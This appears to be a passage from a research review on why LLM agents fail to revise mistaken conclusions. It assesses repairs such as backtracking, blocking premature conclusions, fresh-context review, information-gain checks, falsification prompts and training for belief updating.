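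*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that agent design (the "harness") could matter more than the model on long programming tasks. In six of nine comparisons, changing the design reversed which of two models did better. One of the improvements came mainly from adding steps to verify results and recover from errors, which suggests that such steps could also help agents revise their conclusions.

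*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven agent designs and found mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on the design. By one measure of success, stronger models' scores varied less between designs (a correlation of −0.73), but by another, model strength and this variation were only weakly related (+0.16).

Small differences in results between designs can be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of whole designs ran each combination of model and design only once or twice, too few times to separate the design's effect from variation between reruns. It also cites research in which models trained on runs from one design lost up to 29 points when run in another. For such a model, it makes little sense to ask whether the fault lies in the model or the design, because training has fitted the model to one design.

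### An experiment that would separate the two causes

To separate the causes, researchers would need to run every model in every design and measure revision directly. *MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a way to analyse the results. For model *m*, design *h* and repeated run *s*, it splits the score into

$$y_{mhs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhs}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's effect, β is the design's effect, and ε is variation between reruns. The interaction, γ, is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular design than the two separate effects would predict.

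Applied to the six average scores from the Ríos-García study, this method attributes about 77% of the variation to the model, 5% to the design and 18% to the interaction between the two. Averages alone can't separate out variation between reruns. The model is still the largest factor in success, but most of the design's effect is in the interaction, which the study's statistical models left out.

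For revision, the score should be the share of wrong answers that the agent corrects after reading a decisive passage. The following invented results show what different causes would look like:

| Cause of the failures | Weak model, plain loop | Weak model, belief protocol | Strong model, plain loop | Strong model, belief protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40% | 42% | 80% | 82% |
| Design | 40% | 80% | 42% | 82% |
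| Both: only the strong model can use the protocol | 40% | 42% | 50% | 85% |

Takahara and Mizoguchi's results with weaker models make the last pattern plausible, but they did not measure correction rates.

The designs would need to differ in ways that could affect revision. One might keep the full history, another a running summary, and a third might have a fresh copy of the model check the answer without seeing how the agent reached it. Each combination should have the same token budget. Otherwise, a design could score higher just by allowing more reasoning. As in any test of revision, researchers should also include false documents that contradict right answers.

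Researchers could plant the same wrong answers in every model by using fictional subjects, but the experiment would also need real subjects to include the effect of what the models learned in training.

Finally, the researchers should run each test twice, once with the decisive passage in the context and once with the agent searching for itself. If a design raises the correction rate only when the agent searches, it helps the agent find the evidence. If it also raises the rate when the passage is supplied, it changes how the model uses evidence it already has.

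## What attempted repairs show about the causes

A repair supports an explanation if it removes the supposed cause, such as the agent's access to its earlier answer, and the agent then corrects more of its mistakes. The support is weaker if the repair also gives the model more text, more attempts or more time to reason, and weaker still if nobody counted how often the agent gave up a correct answer.

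Three simple repairs have raised accuracy for some models: giving the agent a decisive passage, making it open a page before it answers, and telling it to look for contrary evidence. Other repairs change how the agent stores or checks its conclusions, or train it to do so differently.

### Returning to an earlier state

When an agent in an ordinary loop discovers that Edith Vale did not design Tarrowby Bridge, its context still contains everything it built on that belief, including the answer Aldmoor. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReAgent*, let the system go back to a point before the mistake. ReAgent runs several copies of GPT-4o in different roles:

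1. One copy splits the question into sub-questions, and another retrieves passages for each.
2. A verifier compares each new piece of evidence with what the system has already accepted.
3. If two statements conflict, the verifier returns to a saved state from before the conflict and drops what came after it.
4. If the conflict involves several copies, a supervisor finds the smallest set of statements that cannot all be true and returns every copy to an earlier state.
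5. A final copy assembles the answer from the statements that remain.

One question was about the fight song of the University of Kansas. The system retrieved two candidates, "I'm a Jayhawk" and "Kansas Song", detected the conflict and returned to the retrieval step. It then chose "Kansas Song" because its source described it as official and gave the year it was adopted. Even after returning to retrieval, the system still had to choose which source to rely on, which is the difficulty described in the fourth explanation.

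ReAgent answered 57.1% of 3,000 questions exactly right, with 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The best rival agent system built on GPT-4o scored 54.4%. The paper's introduction reports an average gain of about 6% over the strongest baselines, but these scores differ by 2.7 percentage points, or 5% in relative terms. ReAgent made 29 model calls per question, compared with one for GPT-4o alone, and cost about four times as much.

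On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 38.1% with no backtracking to 63.0% with both kinds. However, for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the scores without backtracking are identical to those of the plain models elsewhere in the paper, so the version without backtracking may also have lacked the sub-questions and the verifier. A version that could only backtrack all the copies together scored 42.7%, so letting single copies backtrack seems to have added about 20 points, provided nothing else changed. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often the system discarded a correct statement.

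*DeepRewind* tries to stop the agent from settling on a conclusion too early, and also repairs the damage if it does. It adds a control program to an agent that writes research reports. The program keeps a graph that links sources to claims, and claims to hypotheses, plans and draft text. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, the program scores three things from 0 to 1: how far the conclusion would narrow the competing hypotheses (*n*), how much contrary evidence it would push aside (*l*), and how much work it would take to undo (*u*). GPT-4o also estimates the chance *c* that later research would expose a mistake. The program blocks the conclusion if

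$$\frac{n + l + u}{3}\,(1-c) > 0.35$$

The program also blocks any claim that has substantial evidence on both sides. If reliable evidence later contradicts an accepted conclusion and belief in that conclusion falls below 50%, the program withdraws it and marks the plans and text that depend on it as out of date. In the Tarrowby run, it would withdraw "Vale designed the bridge" and the answer "Aldmoor", but keep the accurate finding that Vale came from Aldmoor.

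Compared with the same agent without the program, DeepRewind found 3.6 percentage points more of the reference insights, averaged over four models and two benchmarks of 100 tasks. Its precision rose by 3.1 points. The number of premature commitments, meaning accepted conclusions that evidence from the same run later overturned, fell by 59.1%. That figure matches an average over three GPT-4o experiments with different starting beliefs, in which the rate fell from 34% to 14%. Testing the parts separately with GPT-4o shows where the gain came from:

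| Version | Accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned | Reference insights found on DRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Withdraws conclusions, never blocks them | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocks conclusions, never withdraws them | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

(Withdrawing a conclusion cannot lower the first measure much, because it counts every accepted conclusion that evidence overturned, even if the program then repaired it.)

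Blocking early conclusions helped more than revising them afterwards, but halving the number of premature commitments had only a small effect on the reports. With GPT-4o, the agent still missed about four in five of the reference insights, so premature commitment was probably not the main reason. The measure of premature commitment also favours DeepRewind, because it uses the same thresholds as the program's rule for withdrawing conclusions. The researchers did not check how many of the blocked conclusions were correct. The overhead was low, at 14% more time and about 5% more tokens.

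### Hiding the earlier answer

If agents are anchored to what they have already written, a copy of the model that has never seen the earlier work should find more mistakes. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review them in four ways:

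| Review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, text only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Fresh context, text and the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same conversation | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

(The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were right.)

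A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, although the two also differed in language. The fresh review's lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives. Song later excluded one run whose records could not be verified, tested the average of the remaining runs, and withdrew two of the three claims.

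This is weak support for anchoring because Song planted the errors, so they did not come from the model's own reasoning. A search agent could anchor more strongly on a conclusion it reached itself. Song cites Tsui (2026), in which models often missed errors in their own output that they corrected in identical text from elsewhere. Hiding an answer can also make a model overreact to criticism, as Gemma did when it could not see the answer being criticized. The false alarms are the closest result here to wrong revisions, and a fresh context produced fewer of them.

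### Choosing the most informative check

An agent may be willing to revise but spend its searches on pages that could not change its answer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, designed a system that looks for the check most likely to separate rival answers. The model first attempts a task ten times. The same model then checks its work, with no answer key:

1. One copy finds the claims on which the ten attempts disagree and tests the rival versions against the source files.
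2. A second copy, which cannot see the first one's work, takes claims on which all ten agree and looks for evidence that they are wrong.
3. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it.

In one example, the task is to find a company's revenue in its final report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft, and one gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. The first copy finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the correct amount is 120 million. The second copy finds that the currency is euros, although all three attempts gave dollars.

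To choose among possible checks, the first copy prefers the one with the largest expected information gain:

$$\text{Gain}(\chi) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(b) - H(b \mid \text{result of } \chi)\big], \qquad H(b) = -\sum_v b(v)\log_2 b(v)$$

Here χ is a check, *b* gives the model's current belief in each possible answer *v*, and *H* measures its uncertainty in bits. Suppose the Tarrowby agent is 80% sure that Vale designed the bridge, with Thomas Reeve as the only alternative. Its uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and it could check three things:

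| Check | Belief in Vale if the source names Vale | Belief in Vale if the source names Reeve | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread Vale's biography for a home town | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Open an independent travel site, right 70% of the time | 90% | 63% | 0.08 bits |
| Open the building contract, right 90% of the time | 97% | 31% | 0.36 bits |

The contract is the best choice, and the only one of the three that could change the answer. The model roughly estimates the gain instead of calculating it.

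The formula helps an overconfident agent less. When the agent is 99% confident in Vale, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so no check can score higher than that, however good the source. The second copy compensates by challenging claims that nobody disputes.

The researchers compared VeriHarness with simpler methods on five benchmarks of office and coding tasks. The checking methods all used the same ten attempts. The table gives average scores:

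| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Same tools, free to check, choose and revise | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without its library of checks | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

VeriHarness's library consists of 18 short guides on how to read files as evidence and what usually goes wrong in them. A guide might include an instruction to check whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Without the library, VeriHarness was less than a point better than a model that chose its own way of checking. The models therefore seem to have failed more because they didn't know where to look than because they were unwilling to revise. Separating the two investigations added only 0.8 points.

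Agreement between attempts did not reliably show that an answer was correct. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting work, 34% of the values on which all ten Opus attempts agreed were wrong. Choosing the best attempt raised the score by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and by 0.6 points where they agreed. In about 70% of the shared errors that remained, the second copy of the model had tested an earlier, correct result and missed the mistake in a later step.

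Zhang and colleagues checked for wrong revisions. On APEX-Agents, the second copy never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but this result does not cover claims on which the attempts disagreed. Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and the full version with revision cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the ten attempts themselves, which cost roughly $4 each. The tasks involved files, and the model did not have to search the web for sources.

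### Prompts that encourage disproof

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, used a puzzle from psychology to test whether models look for evidence against their own guesses. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit.

Suppose the first numbers are 2, 4, 6, the rule is "any increasing numbers", and the model guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Testing 8, 10, 12 cannot reveal the mistake because those numbers fit both the guess and the rule, but testing 1, 2, 3 can because they fit only the rule. The researchers measured the ratio of tests that did not fit the model's guess to tests that did.

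They then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to reverse a property of its last three numbers. *Dual-Goal* asks the model to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that do not.

The abstract reports that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. The five models that did not reason averaged 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal.

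The measure of bias and the success rate did not always move together:

| Model | What changed | Tests against the guess, per test that fitted it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Think-in-Opposites | 0.14 → 0.54 | 41% → 61% |
| QwQ-32B | Think-in-Opposites | 0.36 → 0.37 | 50% → 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dual-Goal | 0.37 → 0.53 | 21% → 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning switched on, ordinary prompt | 0.50 → 0.14 | 33% → 41% |

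Llama ran more tests that could disprove its guess but solved no more puzzles, perhaps because it could not work out a better rule from the results. Qwen3-32B solved more puzzles with reasoning than without it, while running far fewer such tests. Across all the models, though, those that ran more of these tests tended to succeed more often.

The scoring cannot detect wrong revisions, because a game counts as a success if any of the model's guesses is right, even if the model later abandons that guess. For the reasoning models with recorded token counts, the effect of the prompts on turn length ranged from a 17% decrease to a 97% increase.

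### Making the agent write down its beliefs

Some agents overlook evidence that is plainly in their context. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in simulated worlds described in text. In one illustration, the agent sees a knife on the table, then writes that it still needs to find one. In agents trained on example runs, this kind of neglect occurred in 77% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones.

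The researchers took 100 such cases from each of two trained agents and compared the probabilities the agents gave to "yes" and "no" when asked questions such as "Is the key currently in the box?". Before acting, the agents had no strong belief. After acting, but before seeing the result, they strongly favored the wrong answer. Seeing the result changed that belief only slightly. The researchers call this *belief inertia*.

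When the researchers added a description of the true state of the world, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks. The first explanation cannot account for these failures, because the observation was already in the context. But the description may have contained more than the fact the agent had overlooked.

In one attempted repair, the agent writes down what it expected to see after each action, compares this with what it saw, and rewrites a summary of its beliefs, which replaces the full history. With DeepSeek V3.2, this raised success by 0.7 to 3.1 points over a ReAct agent. The gains were generally larger when the repair was part of training, though the researchers trained only much smaller models. In a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 18.0 points.

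In Wang and colleagues' formula, the model receives the result before it writes its expectation, so the expectation may not be a real prediction. Feedback in these worlds is also always true, so the experiment doesn't test whether the repair would make an agent too ready to believe a false document.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, require a more exact record from scientific agents. The agent keeps several rival hypotheses, each in the form of a causal model: a diagram of which quantities affect which, with an equation for each effect. It then repeats five steps:

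1. Choose the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most.
2. Record each hypothesis's prediction before running the experiment.
3. Compare the predictions with the result and write down what each hypothesis got wrong.
4. Revise each hypothesis as little as possible, adjusting numbers before changing the diagram.
5. Reject any revised hypothesis that contradicts earlier results.

The last step guards against wrong revisions, since a hypothesis cannot survive by explaining the newest result at the expense of older ones.

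On the invented physical worlds of *DiscoverPhysics*, EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate from 7% to 56% and used about a quarter fewer experiments. Four other methods for improving agents through experience reached at most 11% with GPT-5.5. EvoSCM also raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 2% to 38%.

These gains fit the finding in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* that models revise readily when they can see a prediction next to the result that contradicts it. However, EvoSCM also adds rival hypotheses, equations, a way to choose experiments and a check against old results, so the record of beliefs may explain only part of the gains. Claims on web pages rarely allow such precise predictions, and they can be false in ways that the results of a simulated experiment cannot.

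### Training models to revise

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, trained models to update beliefs when the evidence changes, preserve them when it does not, and ignore noise. In one kind of puzzle in their benchmark, BeliefTrack, the model lists which rules fit the number triples it has seen so far. In the other, it lists which faults could explain the readings from an electrical circuit. A program works out the correct list after every message.

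The program tests updating by correcting an earlier piece of evidence, which can bring back a possibility the model had ruled out. It tests preservation by adding evidence that changes nothing. It tests the effect of noise by adding irrelevant text to a puzzle the model has solved and checking whether the model still solves it.

For training, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for the overlap between the model's list and the correct one:

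$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{number of items in both lists}}{\text{number of items in either list}}$$

If the only possible fault is a broken resistor and the model lists that and one other, it scores 1/2. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates on the rule puzzles:

| Version | Failed to preserve | Failed to update | Failed to ignore noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Untrained, with instructions for tracking beliefs | 49% | 69% | 81% |
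| Trained only on circuit puzzles | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| Trained only on rule puzzles | 6% | 8% | 19% |

These rates look high partly because a puzzle counted as a failure if any of its three runs failed. If the runs were independent, the 60% and 8% would correspond to failure rates of about 26% and 3% per run.

Instructing the model to keep a list of valid evidence and recheck every possibility after a correction made updating slightly worse. Training reduced all three kinds of failure, and the improvement carried over to the other puzzle. The trained model also ignored noise better, although its training had included none, and its scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge did not fall.

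Among these repairs, BeliefTrack is the clearest test of whether improving how a model updates its beliefs also makes it drop sound ones, and it found no such effect. But the messages label each correction as a correction, and the corrections are always valid. The model never has to decide whether to believe a source, so the training may not help an agent that finds a county history contradicting a biography.

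Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, argue that ordinary training can itself discourage good searching. They measure how far an agent is from the truth by

$$\Psi = -\log b(s^*)$$

where *b*(*s*\*) is the agent's belief in the correct answer. Ψ is zero for an agent that is certain of the truth and grows as its belief in it falls. The theory assumes that an agent makes larger errors in updating its beliefs the further it is from the truth. Past some point, those errors cancel out whatever it learns from new evidence, and on average it stops making progress. The researchers call this region a *belief trap*.

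A trapped agent typically repeats itself until the run ends in failure. Training that rewards only the final result then penalizes the whole run, including useful early questions. In failed runs by a small Qwen model, the estimated credit for the early steps drifted below zero.

T³ ends a training run early when signs such as repeated questions suggest that the agent has stopped making progress. Across five puzzle tasks, it raised performance by up to 30 points and used up to 34% fewer tokens in training. This supports the fifth explanation's suggestion that rewarding only final answers can teach poor habits. But T³ removes the stalled part of a run, so it doesn't directly teach an agent how to recover once it has stalled. The main results count solved tasks and don't separate wrong revisions from other failures.

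Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to behave the same way without the two prompts as they had with them. The trained models showed less confirmation bias and succeeded more often on the Blicket test, a different puzzle about discovering rules by experiment. They also corrected more of their wrong solutions to math problems.

### Which explanations gain support

The repairs that change what an agent checks support the fifth explanation more than the others. VeriHarness improved mainly when its library specified what the model should look for, and DeepRewind gained more by delaying conclusions than by withdrawing them. In both cases, the model could often reach a better answer once it had a reason to keep looking.

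Attempts to remove anchoring offer less support for it as a cause. A fresh context was not clearly better than a single review in the same conversation, and using separate contexts raised VeriHarness's score by less than a point. Belief inertia is better evidence that some agents fail to use what they have read, though those agents were built on small models. In both the household tasks and BeliefTrack, training helped such models more than prompting did, so part of this failure probably lies in the model itself.

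None of these repairs removes the need to find the evidence. Supplying a decisive passage raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 51 points, far more than the gains from ReAgent or DeepRewind, the two repairs that dealt with documents an agent had to retrieve. The repairs also didn't isolate the effect of trained-in knowledge, so they neither support nor weaken the third explanation.

Several repairs improved the agents' process much more than their answers. DeepRewind more than halved premature commitments but raised recall by only a few points, and Llama tested its guesses more severely without solving more puzzles. Keeping a list of open sub-questions helped agents collect evidence on MuSiQue but barely reduced their wrong answers. In each case, the agent still had to find the right answer after avoiding or dropping a wrong one.
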